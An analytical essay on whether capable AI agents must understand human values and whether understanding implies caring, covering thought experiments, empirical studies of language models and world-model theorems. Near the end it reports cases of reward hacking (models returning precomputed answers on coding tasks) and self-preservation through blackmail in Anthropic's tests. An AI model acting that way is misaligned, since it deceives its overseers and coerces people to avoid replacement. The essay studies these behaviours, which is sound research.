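A commenter called Kawoomba suggested that a paperclip maximiser couldn't easily avoid having feelings. To predict a person in pain almost perfectly, it might have to run a program that works the same way that person's mind does. If the person feels pain, so would the program. Part of the paperclip maximiser would then be suffering, and we might say the whole maximiser is, since we say a person is in pain even though only part of her brain produces it.

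Yudkowsky replied that a good prediction doesn't have to copy the process it predicts. His example was the Goodstein sequence, which follows a fixed rule and always ends at 0, whatever number it starts from. If it starts from 4, the number of steps has more than 121 million digits. A program that prints "0" gets the same final answer immediately. Similarly, an agent might predict that a man will let go of a hot pan without reproducing what he feels.

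A paperclip maximiser might not always find a way to predict people without modelling them in detail, especially when their decisions are complicated. Yudkowsky thought it quite likely that an accurate enough model of somebody in pain would feel pain, and he saw no reason why a paperclip maximiser would avoid running one. A machine that tested a million threats on such models might therefore cause a great deal of suffering before it threatened anyone in the outside world.

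But the suffering would change the machine's plans only if the simulated person had some control over them. Suppose the machine simulates a worker to see whether he will return to a dangerous job. The simulated worker screams, and the machine records that he won't go back. The part of the machine that makes plans receives only this prediction about staffing.

If the machine in this case understands the worker's pain, then a mind can fully understand agony and remain unmoved. If it doesn't, then even a perfect working copy of the sufferer isn't enough for understanding, which also requires that the pain reach the part of the machine that makes decisions and affect it as it affects the worker. This requirement makes P5 almost true by definition. A machine that met it would care about pain because of how its parts were connected, and an engineer who wanted paperclips could leave out that connection.

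### Psychopathy as evidence

A commenter called Shminux gave psychopaths as a human example of understanding without concern, since they can manipulate people very skilfully without sharing their distress. Pearce agreed that a psychopath can often predict people's behaviour better than they can themselves, and knows that his victims suffer. But Pearce called psychopathy a cognitive deficit. He contrasted it with mirror-touch synaesthesia, in which people feel a touch on their own bodies when they see somebody else touched. He argued that someone who felt his victims' pain in this way couldn't run a death camp, because it would be like hurting himself.

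In 2010, the psychologist Alice Jones and colleagues compared four groups of boys, 96 in total, aged 9 to 16, to test whether someone can understand what others think without responding to their feelings, or the reverse. Boys with psychopathic tendencies were as good as the comparison group at working out what other people thought, but said they would care less about people they had hurt. Autistic boys had more trouble working out what others thought, but reported as much concern for victims as the comparison group did. This counts against Pearce's habit of describing the unfeeling paperclip maximiser as an extreme case of autism. The researchers measured concern partly by asking the boys, so some may have given answers they thought sounded tough or kind.

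Pearce could say that the psychopathic boys were missing acquaintance with other people's pain. In 2013 the neuroscientist Jean Decety and colleagues scanned 121 male prisoners while they looked at pictures of painful injuries. In the most psychopathic prisoners, brain areas involved in responding to pain reacted normally when they imagined the injury happening to themselves, but abnormally when they imagined it happening to somebody else. They apparently knew what pain was like, yet could think about a stranger's pain without the usual reaction.

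Part of the problem may be that psychopathic offenders can share other people's feelings to some extent but usually don't. Also in 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues showed 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men videos of hands caressing, hitting or rejecting each other. At first, the offenders showed less of the brain activity that occurs when people have such experiences themselves. When the researchers told everyone to try to feel what the people in the videos felt, the groups differed much less.

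The two scanning studies partly conflict, since deliberately imagining another person's pain didn't produce a normal response in Decety's prisoners. Meffert's sample was small, and brain activity is an indirect sign of what somebody feels. But if her result is right, an agent could have the ability to share feelings and use it only when convenient, such as to win someone's trust. This would be a problem for Pearce, who would have to say that occasional sharing isn't full understanding.

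The human evidence supports the claim that predictive skill, acquaintance with one's own pain and concern for others don't have to occur together. Human brains share a design that usually produces all three, so it would be surprising if machines of a quite different design always had to combine them. The evidence doesn't prove that a mind could feel all of another's pain and not be moved, since no one, psychopaths included, does that.

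### Moral truths as discoveries

Some moral realists, who think that moral claims can be true regardless of what anyone thinks of them, make an argument that doesn't depend on the agent feeling pain. A capable mind discovers that there are infinitely many prime numbers, whatever it wants and wherever it comes from. If "causing needless agony is wrong" is a truth of the same kind, a capable mind should discover that too. According to motivational internalism, it would then have some motive to stop.

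Yudkowsky accepts much of this. He thinks that moral claims are true or false, that suffering really is bad, and that a paperclip maximiser could work this out. But the maximiser would see no reason to act on that fact, just as people can agree that an action would produce more paperclips and see no reason to take it.

The comparison with mathematics seems to favour him. Knowing that there are infinitely many primes doesn't make anyone want to do anything. An engineer who ignores mathematical truths also builds bridges that fall down, but it is harder to see how a paperclip factory would fail because its owner had missed a moral truth. The owner needs to know what people believe about right and wrong, since they may strike or call the police, but can know this without deciding whether they are right, just as a lawyer can predict a judge's ruling without deciding whether it is right.

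A commenter called whowhowho argued that the agent has to reason better to make more paperclips, that better reasoning means replacing personal bias with objectivity, and that the agent might then notice that its passion for paperclips was itself a personal bias. But a bias in reasoning leads to false beliefs, and the agent needn't have any false belief about paperclips. It can know that nobody else cares for them and that no argument favours them, and still choose the action that leads to the most paperclips.

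The philosopher Steve Petersen offers a more careful argument for optimism. He thinks designers can't fully write down a complicated goal in advance, so a superintelligence with such a goal would have to learn it. To do that, it would have to reason about its own final goals and try to make them fit together. It would also want its goals to fit with those of its future selves and copies. Since it could copy, divide and merge itself, it would see more clearly than people do that no sharp line separates one agent from another. Its reasoning about its own goals could then extend to everyone's, and so become ethical.

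The argument doesn't apply to a simple paperclip maximiser, which has little to learn about its goal, and Petersen presents it only as a reason to think that things may go better than Bostrom fears. The argument's last step is its weakest. A paperclip maximiser cooperates with its copies because they also want paperclips, whether or not there is a sharp line between it and them, so blurring that line wouldn't make it cooperate with an agent that wants something else. An agent can also remove every conflict among its own goals without adopting anyone else's. Omohundro's traveller, for example, could settle on a favourite city without considering other people's preferences.

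### Staying away from dangerous knowledge

If Pearce is right that feeling other people's agony would change an agent's goal, a paperclip maximiser has the same reason to avoid it as Gandhi has to refuse the murder pill. Suppose that it expects 100 units of paperclips if it deals with people using prediction alone. Feeling what they feel would help it handle them better and raise this to 110, unless it stopped wanting paperclips, in which case it would make none. With a probability *r* of losing its goal, it should accept the feeling only if

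110 × (1 − *r*) > 100

which means when *r* is below about 9%.

The agent may also be able to get the benefit with less risk. Shminux said that anyone designing a paperclip maximiser would keep its models of people separate from the part that wants paperclips. Suppose this separation uses up 2 units and has a 1% chance of failing. The separation is then worth 0.99 × 110 − 2 = 106.9, which is better than avoiding the feeling. The agent could instead pay people who have felt pain to advise it. If their advice raises production to 107 and paying them uses up 3 units, delegation is worth 104, so the agent should prefer delegation only if the separation has more than about a 3.6% chance of failing.

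Both methods give the agent a new problem if Pearce is right. A part of its mind that fully understood suffering would, on his theory, want to prevent it. That part might therefore give false predictions to the part that makes plans, such as that a cruel policy would cause a strike when it wouldn't. Human advisers might do the same. The agent would have to check their answers using prediction alone, and if it could do that reliably, it might not need them.

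Whowhowho objected that a paperclip maximiser couldn't avoid dangerous knowledge, because it can't tell in advance which knowledge will be useful and which will change its goal. On this view, it has to examine everything and keep what helps, so it will eventually come to understand suffering. If it refuses to take the risk, it will never get better at making paperclips. Another commenter asked whether Gandhi would read a book of magic that might help him do good but would probably turn him evil. Whowhowho replied that the question assumes Gandhi knows what the book will do.

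But an agent can form a useful estimate without an oracle. In defending the power of pleasure, Pearce repeats the saying "Don't try heroin. It's too good." People who have never taken heroin can understand and follow this advice because they have seen what happened to others. A paperclip maximiser could likewise build 1,000 copies of itself, give them the ability to feel pain, and count how many still made paperclips a year later. If 900 had stopped, it would have an excellent reason not to give itself the same ability, without having felt anything. It might still do badly if its copies differed from it in some important way, or if it stumbled on the experience before it thought to run the test.

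This works for acquaintance because a description of an experience doesn't have the same effect as the experience. It works less well for a moral argument. Suppose the agent's tests show that every copy that reads a certain proof stops making paperclips. If the proof is a trick that disrupts their reasoning, the agent can discard it. But if the copies stopped because the proof is sound, the agent has strong evidence that the proof's conclusion is true, even without reading it. On the moral realist's theory, believing the conclusion is enough to provide a motive, so the agent may already have a motive to stop making paperclips.

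## The genie that knows what you meant, and language models

Few people would build a paperclip maximiser on purpose. A more common worry is that people will ask a machine for something good and get something terrible that fits the wording of the request. Many find this hard to believe, because they think a machine clever enough to be dangerous should also be clever enough to see what its makers meant.

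### A nanny with a dopamine drip

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) attacked stories of this kind. In one of them, people program a superintelligence to maximise human happiness, and it decides the easiest way is to rewire everybody's brain so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. We would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this. Loosemore thinks it makes no sense to suppose that a machine too intelligent for anyone to stop would consider it benevolent to force people into jars.

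Hibbard had raised a similar objection in 2006 to Yudkowsky's example of an AI that learns to value smiling human faces and fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. He pointed out that this AI could take over a galaxy but couldn't tell a tiny picture from a face.

Loosemore blames an assumption he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He argues that a capable machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it often has to stop searching before it has considered everything. If its reasoning led to a plan that horrified its builders, it should suspect that the reasoning had gone wrong. He expects that a real system would notice the contradiction in its design and modify itself to become safe. On his account, understanding people would lead a capable agent to change its goal, whereas Omohundro expected it to protect the goal.

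Suppose the nanny's utility function is the average reading on a device that measures pleasure in the brain. Ordinary care gives a reading of 6, and the jars give 10. When the programmers protest, the nanny becomes 99.9% sure that they never meant this. Their protest is a good reason to check its prediction, because the jars might make people ill. But if it checks and still expects 10, it goes ahead, because its utility function doesn't include what the programmers meant.

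If the utility function instead gave 0 to any plan the programmers hadn't meant, the same belief would reduce the value of the jars to 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, and the nanny would leave people alone. Loosemore is right that a capable machine would look for errors in its reasoning, but wanting the wrong thing is an error only by the programmers' standard, which the first nanny doesn't use.

Loosemore has a better argument about design. The stories assume a machine with an explicit goal statement that is separate from the rest of what it knows. He contrasts this with a system in which many weak constraints influence one another, so that its values draw on the same context as its beliefs. It would interpret "happiness" using everything it had learned about happiness. He noted that nobody had ever built a general intelligence of the first kind, whereas the roughly seven billion humans then alive were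 of the second kind. Today's language models are closer to the second kind too. That makes crude literalism less likely, though human history shows that minds of this kind can do terrible things while knowing that others object.

### The outcome pump

The best-known literal genie, the "outcome pump" in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, has no mind. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If heads leads to a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin will come up tails with odds of 99 to 1.

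Your elderly mother is in a burning building, and you can't go in after her because you use a wheelchair. The pump doesn't understand English, so you show it her photograph and set it so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, far from the centre.

The pump produces this result by selecting among futures. Suppose that without the pump, a neighbour has a 10% chance of carrying your mother 30 metres away, and an explosion has a one-in-a-million chance of throwing her 100 metres. If the pump lets through one in ten million of the futures with the neighbour and one in ten of those with the explosion, the explosion becomes ten times as likely as the rescue. You would never have thought to forbid an explosion, because no rescuer you can imagine would consider using one.

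If you added a rule against explosions, she might instead fall from a window and break her neck. The pump also has a regret button, and it almost always resets futures in which somebody presses the button. A future in which a burning beam crushes you before you reach the button also avoids a reset, so the button can fail to protect you.

Adding rules doesn't work because you care about many things besides distance. You want your mother alive, unburned and not terrified. You would let the family dog die to save her, but you would rather not. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

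In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note saying that the essay is about how much information has to get into what an AI *wants*, not about what a superintelligence could fail to predict. Many readers had taken it to mean that an AI would have trouble understanding human values, a reading he rejects. The example supports him, since the pump has no understanding of any kind and so can't misunderstand the request. Replacing it with a genie that understood you perfectly would make no difference if the genie wanted only to maximise the distance.

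### Understanding that comes too late

Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave this reply to Loosemore in a 2013 essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care". His main point is that programmers have to give an AI its first goal while it is still too simple to understand what they mean. When it later becomes clever enough to understand them completely, it uses that cleverness to pursue the goal it already has.

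The programmers could tell the young AI to adopt better values once it can work out what they are, but this instruction is itself part of the first goal, so they must describe "better values" in terms the young AI can use. If the description is slightly wrong, the AI will grow up to pursue the wrong thing very competently.

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, points out that Bensinger meant a genie that cares a great deal about the exact utility function its makers wrote down, but not about what they intended by it. The title of Bensinger's essay can suggest nearly the opposite, a genie that hears an order and ignores it.

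MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, compares such an AI to people who understand evolution. People who learn that sex became pleasurable because it led to children go on wanting what they wanted before, and don't conclude that contraception is abhorrent.

The comparison with evolution proves that a mind can understand the process that shaped it without adopting that process's "aim", but it is weaker as a forecast. Natural selection has no intentions, as MIRI acknowledges, and it had no way to detect contraception and correct for it. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could only make them want things that usually went with fitness, such as sex and food. Developers would have an option that evolution lacked if they could train a mind that already had the concept they wanted it to care about.

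### What GPT-4 was evidence of

Language models made this a practical possibility. Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which teaches it a good deal of common sense. They train it to behave as an assistant only after that. By 2023, GPT-4 could discuss ethical questions sensibly and usually did what people meant when they phrased a request badly.

Barnett argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. His argument was about what he calls value identification or specification, which means producing an explicit function that rates how good any outcome is, about as accurately as an ordinary person would, in a form that people can read and use. This task lies between understanding human values and caring about them. He granted that MIRI's researchers had never expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values, and he didn't claim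 that GPT-4 cared about them.

A genie that knows your values might lie about them or say nothing, so you would still have no function to put into a machine. But GPT-4 answers when asked about human values, and Barnett expected that people would soon be able to show a similar model an outcome and ask whether it was good.

Barnett cited Soares as evidence that MIRI had thought this would be hard. Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares also used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, calling it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett doubted that near-future AI systems would fail at anything like the cauldron task.

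Soares answered, in a remark that Barnett quotes, that people had always expected an AI to be able to read Wikipedia, watch some humans and work out what they value, and that the hard part was getting it to care. Yudkowsky's 2024 note makes the same distinction. On their view, the complexity of human values matters because an AI's preferences have to include all of it, and being able to describe those values doesn't give a model those preferences.

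Both sides can be right about most of this. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't claim that a superintelligence would misunderstand people, so GPT-4's understanding doesn't refute it. But in 2013, a readable and fairly accurate judge of outcomes would have been very useful to an AI designer, and nobody had one. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't foresee AI using language this well so early.

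People still disagree about how useful it is for a model to judge plans as well as an ordinary person does. Suppose a model rates a million plans and gets all but 100 of them right. Those 100 would be disastrous, but the model gives each of them a score of 10 and gives the best harmless plan a 9. Somebody who picked a plan at random would have a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster. A machine that picked the highest-rated plan would be certain to cause one, because the plans with the highest scores are the ones the model got wrong.

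Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand a judge much better than a person. A year later, he argued more simply that people on LessWrong had feared machines that pursue a flawed goal to its logical extreme, and that language models generally don't behave like that. This fairly describes how they handle ordinary requests. Whether it remains true depends partly on how hard future systems search for plans that score well, since a system that sticks to plans a sensible person would propose will rarely find one that the judge scores wrongly.

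MIRI's side has not become more hopeful. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI that cared about people in nearly the right way could still be catastrophic. An AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including one for humanity to be destroyed. Or it might keep people alive but change them to suit its other preferences, as people might remove painful parasites from nature if they could.

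A footnote on the same page concedes that designers wouldn't have to list every human value with the right weight, because they could in principle build an AI that understands what "do what we mean" means and wants to do it. But the page calls this proposal "alchemy" at present, and says it is more important that an AI let people correct it when they find they have made a mistake.

### Learning first and choosing the goal second

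If the problem with Bensinger's genie is that it understands people too late, developers could try to let an AI understand them before setting its goals. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* (2023) defends this approach. It starts from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's claim, in a public debate, that a machine smarter than humans in every respect must have the common sense to see why people had asked it to fix climate change, and so wouldn't do it by eliminating them.

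The essay agrees with Bensinger that knowledge doesn't supply goals. But it argues that early writers on AI safety thought goals must be set before an AI learns anything because they expected that it might improve so suddenly that it would escape before anyone could adjust it. Neural networks have turned out to learn at a fairly predictable pace, at least below human level. Developers can therefore stop training partway, when a network understands a good deal about people but isn't yet dangerous, and use that understanding to set its goals.

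Developers already do something like this when they train language models on human ratings of their answers. A limited number of ratings has a broad effect because the model already has concepts such as politeness and harm, and the ratings only have to pick out the right ones. Another method is to build an agent around a language model and state its goals in plain English.

The researcher Steve Byrnes has sketched a more direct method for an AI with a separate component, called a critic, that rates its thoughts and plans. Developers would pause training, get the AI to think about human flourishing, and record which parts of the network became active. They would then set the critic to give that pattern of activity a high value. From then on, the AI would favour plans it associated with flourishing, and nobody would have to define flourishing in code.

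Goal preservation would then help the developers, because if they install a good goal at the halfway point, the AI should help to protect it afterwards. But the AI would also protect a goal that was slightly wrong, and the concept the developers point to is only as good as the AI's understanding at that moment. As the AI learns more, its idea of flourishing may change, much as Soares's diamond maker could no longer find any carbon once it had a better theory of physics.

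The essay concedes that its methods would produce only a loose match with human values, and only in situations like those in training. It leaves open whether the match would last. Timing is also difficult, because if developers stop training too early, the AI's concepts will be crude, and if they stop too late, it may already have goals and a reason to hide them.

### How well models predict human judgements

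The plan relies on models having an accurate idea of what people value. By 2025, they were very good at predicting ordinary social judgements. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) gave people and several models the same sets of scenarios about everyday behaviour and measured how far their answers were from the correct ones. The models had smaller errors than nearly every individual person.

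Part of this advantage probably comes from averaging. One person's answers reflect her own upbringing and quirks, while a model has learned from the writing of millions of people, whose quirks largely cancel out. The result is still predictive understanding, which a machine would need to avoid offending people or to blend in with them.

Predicting one society's norms is easier than predicting how norms differ between societies. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) asked models to recall a country's norms, reason about whether people there would find a particular behaviour acceptable, and give a score from −1 to 1. Each question was asked five times and the scores were averaged. For the best models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the scores had a correlation of at least 0.85 with people's answers in surveys. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose and fell exactly in step. These models are now old,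 so the result is better read as a minimum for what current ones can do.

But a high correlation can hide a serious mistake. Suppose the true acceptability scores for some behaviour in three countries are −0.8, 0 and 0.8, and a model gives −0.2, 0 and 0.2. The correlation is 1, but the differences between the model's scores are only a quarter of their true size. If the model relied on these scores, it might treat a grave insult in the first country as a minor lapse.

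*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found an error in this direction. It compared models with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies judged 15 everyday behaviours in each of 10 situations. The models made societies look too similar and also got some of the differences wrong.

This failure matters for Barnett's argument, because a function that reflects human values has to reflect them even where people disagree. It matters less for the claim that models know what their own developers want. None of these tests shows what a model would do with its knowledge.

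### Persuasion

Persuasion is a more practical test because it requires a model to use what it knows about people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

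The AI systems moved people's ratings 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for cash prizes. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

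The researchers traced the AI systems' advantage over the experts to speed and length rather than a better understanding of people. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching vanished. The limit also reduced the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims was a better predictor of how persuasive a conversation would be than the number of *accurate* claims.

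The researchers also told the AI systems which strategy to use, based on earlier studies of what persuades people, so some of the understanding of human psychology came from the instructions. Even so, an AI has to be able to follow an objection and choose a relevant answer just to tie with some of the world's best debaters at their own speed and length.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. The experiments are good evidence that AI systems can influence what people do in the next few minutes, but weaker evidence that they deeply understand what people care about.

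### Stating a norm and breaking it

Bensinger's essay was about a hypothetical machine. Since then, developers and outside testers have seen real systems whose conduct did not match their knowledge.

In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described models that cheated on programming tasks. One model, told to write a faster program, instead found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned that. In older examples of this kind, a simple system exploited a badly written score because it had no understanding of what its designers wanted. The models METR tested could explain which behaviour was undesirable and why, and claimed they would never cheat.

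The same month, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a report on 16 models from several companies. The researchers had each model manage the email of a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model discovered that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose him. Some wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then sent the threat. When the researchers told the models not to use personal information as leverage, the models blackmailed him less often but didn't stop.

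The researchers designed the scenario to leave a model few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the results don't show how often models would behave like this in ordinary work. A model may also have treated the scenario as a story and written what a character in it would do. Still, some models stated the rule just before making threats, so ignorance of the rule can't explain those threats.

These models also differ somewhat from Bensinger's genie, which has one clear goal and gives no weight to what people think of its methods. The instruction against using personal information had some effect on the models. This suggests that the norm influenced them but was sometimes outweighed by something else, such as finishing their task, as often happens with people who cheat on their taxes.

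The difference affects what developers can do. If a norm has no influence on a system, they have to find a way to give it some. If it has too little, they can try to strengthen it by training the system in situations where following the norm makes the task harder. Explaining the norm again won't help much in either case.

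## Whether a capable agent can lack a piece of knowledge

The models that sent blackmail threats in Anthropic's tests could explain why blackmail was wrong. They had learned this from human writing, along with much that they may never have needed. But an agent trained differently might be just as capable without knowing such things. Since 1970, several researchers have tried to prove that a successful agent must have certain knowledge, however it was trained.

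### The good regulator theorem

In cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, a regulator is anything that acts to keep some outcome steady. Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove the claim in their title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They hoped the proof would give brain science a theoretical basis. Since a brain regulates its owner's survival, it would have to contain a model of its owner's surroundings.

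In Conant and Ashby's setting, the system is in some state, the regulator responds, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. They count regulation as successful when the outcome has the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how much it varies. If a regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by favouring whichever response leads to the more common outcome. The best regulators therefore use several responses to one state only when all of them lead to the same outcome, and they can drop all but one without loss. The simplest of the best regulators gives a single fixed response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system.

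That is much less than most people mean by a model. A cellar with thick walls keeps wine at the same temperature in any weather by doing nothing, which is a fixed response to every state. A bad result can also have low entropy. If a gardener waters her plants and 90% of them survive, the entropy is about 0.47 bits per plant, but it is 0 if she never waters them and they all die. The theorem covers only the simplest of the best regulators. Conant and Ashby say that other regulators may do equally well without being models, and call these "unnecessarily complex".

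The AI safety researcher John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says the 1970 paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a piece of mathematics. In his own version, the regulator has to decide what to remember before it knows what its task will be. It is like a clerk who reads a file about a town, hands it back, and later has to answer one question about it. She needs to write down only one number if the question is always about the population, but her notes have to cover the whole file if the question could be about anything in it. The variety of possible tasks likewise forces the regulator to keep a full picture of its system.

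Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repair the theorem in a different way. They prove that whenever an agent keeps things within acceptable limits, an observer can consistently describe it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. An observer might treat a thermostat's "on" state as the belief that the room is below 20 degrees. But the beliefs may be trivial, as they would be for the cellar, and they depend partly on the observer's choices. Wentworth points out in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) that biologists often describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information and keeping an internal model of the world, although the mathematics they use for it describes only a simple dynamical system.

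We can't learn much about whether a superintelligence would understand people from a theorem that applies to thermostats and bacteria. We need to assume more about what the agent can do.

### Coping when the world changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent still makes good decisions after many kinds of change to its environment, it must have learned which things cause which.

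For example, a housing association has a program that sets aside money for late rent whenever it predicts that fewer than 80% of tenants will pay on time. Half the tenants get a polite reminder each month, and 90% of them pay on time, compared with 60% of the others. Perhaps the reminders work, or perhaps the staff send them only to reliable tenants. As long as the same tenants keep getting reminders, the program can predict the rent equally well with either explanation. But if the association starts sending reminders to everybody, 90% will pay on time if reminders work and only 75% if they don't. The program then has to get the cause right to decide correctly whether to set money aside.

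An observer can work out the size of the effect from the program's decisions. Suppose the association will remind everybody with probability *m* and nobody otherwise. If reminders raise the rate from 60% to 90%, the expected rate is 60 + 30*m*, and the program should stop setting money aside when *m* passes two-thirds. An observer who knows the 60% figure and sees the program change its decision there can infer that it acts as if a reminder adds 30 percentage points. Richens and Everitt's proof also mixes changes in different proportions to find where the best decision switches.

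For an agent that always decides perfectly, this recovers the whole causal structure behind whatever affects its utility, except in a few finely balanced cases. If the agent falls slightly short, the error in the recovered structure grows in proportion to the shortfall, and an observer may miss some weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with a good causal model has what it needs to decide well after any of these changes.

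The assumptions are strong, though. The agent has to cope with changes to every relevant part of its environment, including parts it can't observe, although it is told what has changed. Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decisions don't affect the environment it is predicting. The rent program fits this assumption, but an agent that bargains with or persuades people doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect the proof could work without this second assumption.

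### Betting on ten polite requests

A later theorem does cover agents that act on their surroundings. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can be given many different goals, each made up of steps such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher". They assume that, for every goal up to a certain length, the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that an observer can reconstruct the probabilities governing the agent's environment from its choices, without looking inside it.

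Suppose a person accepts any polite request with probability 0.7. We tell the agent to make ten polite requests of this person, but first it must bet on how many the person will accept. If it raises its left hand, it succeeds if the person accepts at most *k* requests, and if it raises its right hand, it succeeds if the person accepts more than *k*.

| *k* | Chance that at most *k* accept | Chance that more than *k* accept | What a good agent bets on |
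|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

The agent changes sides at *k* = 7, so the probability must be between about 0.65 and 0.74. Outside that range, the agent would have changed sides at some other number. With 100 requests it would change sides at 70, which narrows the range to between about 0.694 and 0.704.

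This works even if the agent is imperfect. If it bet on the wrong side at *k* = 7, it would succeed 38% of the time instead of 62%, which is only about 62% of the best possible rate. An agent that always achieved at least 90% of the best rate couldn't make that mistake. It could bet on the wrong side only where the two chances were close, which would make our estimate slightly less precise.

By asking about every situation, action and result in this way, we get a full set of estimated probabilities. If *P* is a true probability, *P̂* is our estimate and *n* is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, then

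|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When *P* is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 if *n* is 101 and at most about 0.03 if *n* is 401. Even an agent that succeeds only half as often as possible must have an accurate model if it maintains that rate on long enough goals.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If somebody has a 0.1% chance of calling the police in response to a request, the same formula with *n* = 101 allows an error of almost 0.5 percentage points, several times the probability itself. The agent could be competent by this standard without knowing that anyone ever calls the police. That might matter a great deal to its designers, since the reactions that would stop a dangerous plan may be rare.

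The result also doesn't apply to agents that care only about what happens next. Such an agent might need to know that polite requests work better than rude ones, but not how often either works. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent chooses perfectly, its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

They also tested the method on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The environment was tiny, but the result suggests that the theorem's assumptions are stricter than they need to be.

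This fits what researchers have found inside some neural networks. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment in which a language model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello learned to represent the positions of the pieces. When the experimenters altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to match.

### Agents that randomise and agents that can't see everything

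The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and can see the complete state of its environment. Agents that deal with people can rarely see the complete state, because they can't see what those people are thinking.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that a capable agent can't avoid learning about its environment by making random choices. In the betting example, an agent that tossed a coin at *k* = 8 would succeed half the time, which is only 59% of the best possible rate. An agent that has to do better than that must choose "at most 8" more than half the time. The reconstruction is less precise than for an agent that never randomises, and δ has to be below one-half. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original statement of the theorem suggests.

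Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average, and works out what an agent has to remember when it can't see everything. Suppose two colleagues look equally friendly this morning, but the agent insulted one of them yesterday. The insulted colleague has a 20% chance of agreeing to a request, and the other has an 80% chance. If the agent's memory doesn't distinguish them, it has to make the same bet about whether each will agree. For one of them, that bet succeeds 20% of the time when the opposite bet would succeed 80% of the time, a loss of 75% of the best rate. Averaged over both colleagues, the loss is 37.5%. An agent that is often in this position and loses less than that must have some record of the insult.

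When an agent can see only part of its environment, simple bets for or against an event don't always reveal the exact probability it assigns to that event. It helps to have the agent choose between a bet and a lottery ticket for the same prize. For example, the agent might prefer a bet that a person will accept an offer to a ticket with a 65% chance of winning, but prefer a ticket with a 75% chance to the bet. It must then treat the person's chance of accepting as between 65% and 75%.

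### What this implies about understanding people

An agent that succeeds at a wide range of goals involving people must contain a lot of information about how people respond. That information will include much of what people value, because their values affect what they accept, refuse, report and resist. If some of the goals depend on whether people will call a decision unfair, the agent must also be able to predict that.

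Such an agent couldn't delete this information and still succeed at all the same goals. If it did still succeed, we could reconstruct the information from its choices, so the agent wouldn't have deleted it. The earlier calculation of the resources needed to keep a faculty left open whether an agent could save storage by deleting the knowledge while staying as competent. The theorems show that it can't, however much storage the knowledge takes.

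It can give up both, however. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish two things if none of its goals depends on the difference. The theorems are about agents that can handle many goals, while the paperclip maximiser has only one final goal. As long as it depended on people, its instrumental goals would require it to make many of the same distinctions. But it might need only a rough idea of how people grieve, or none at all.

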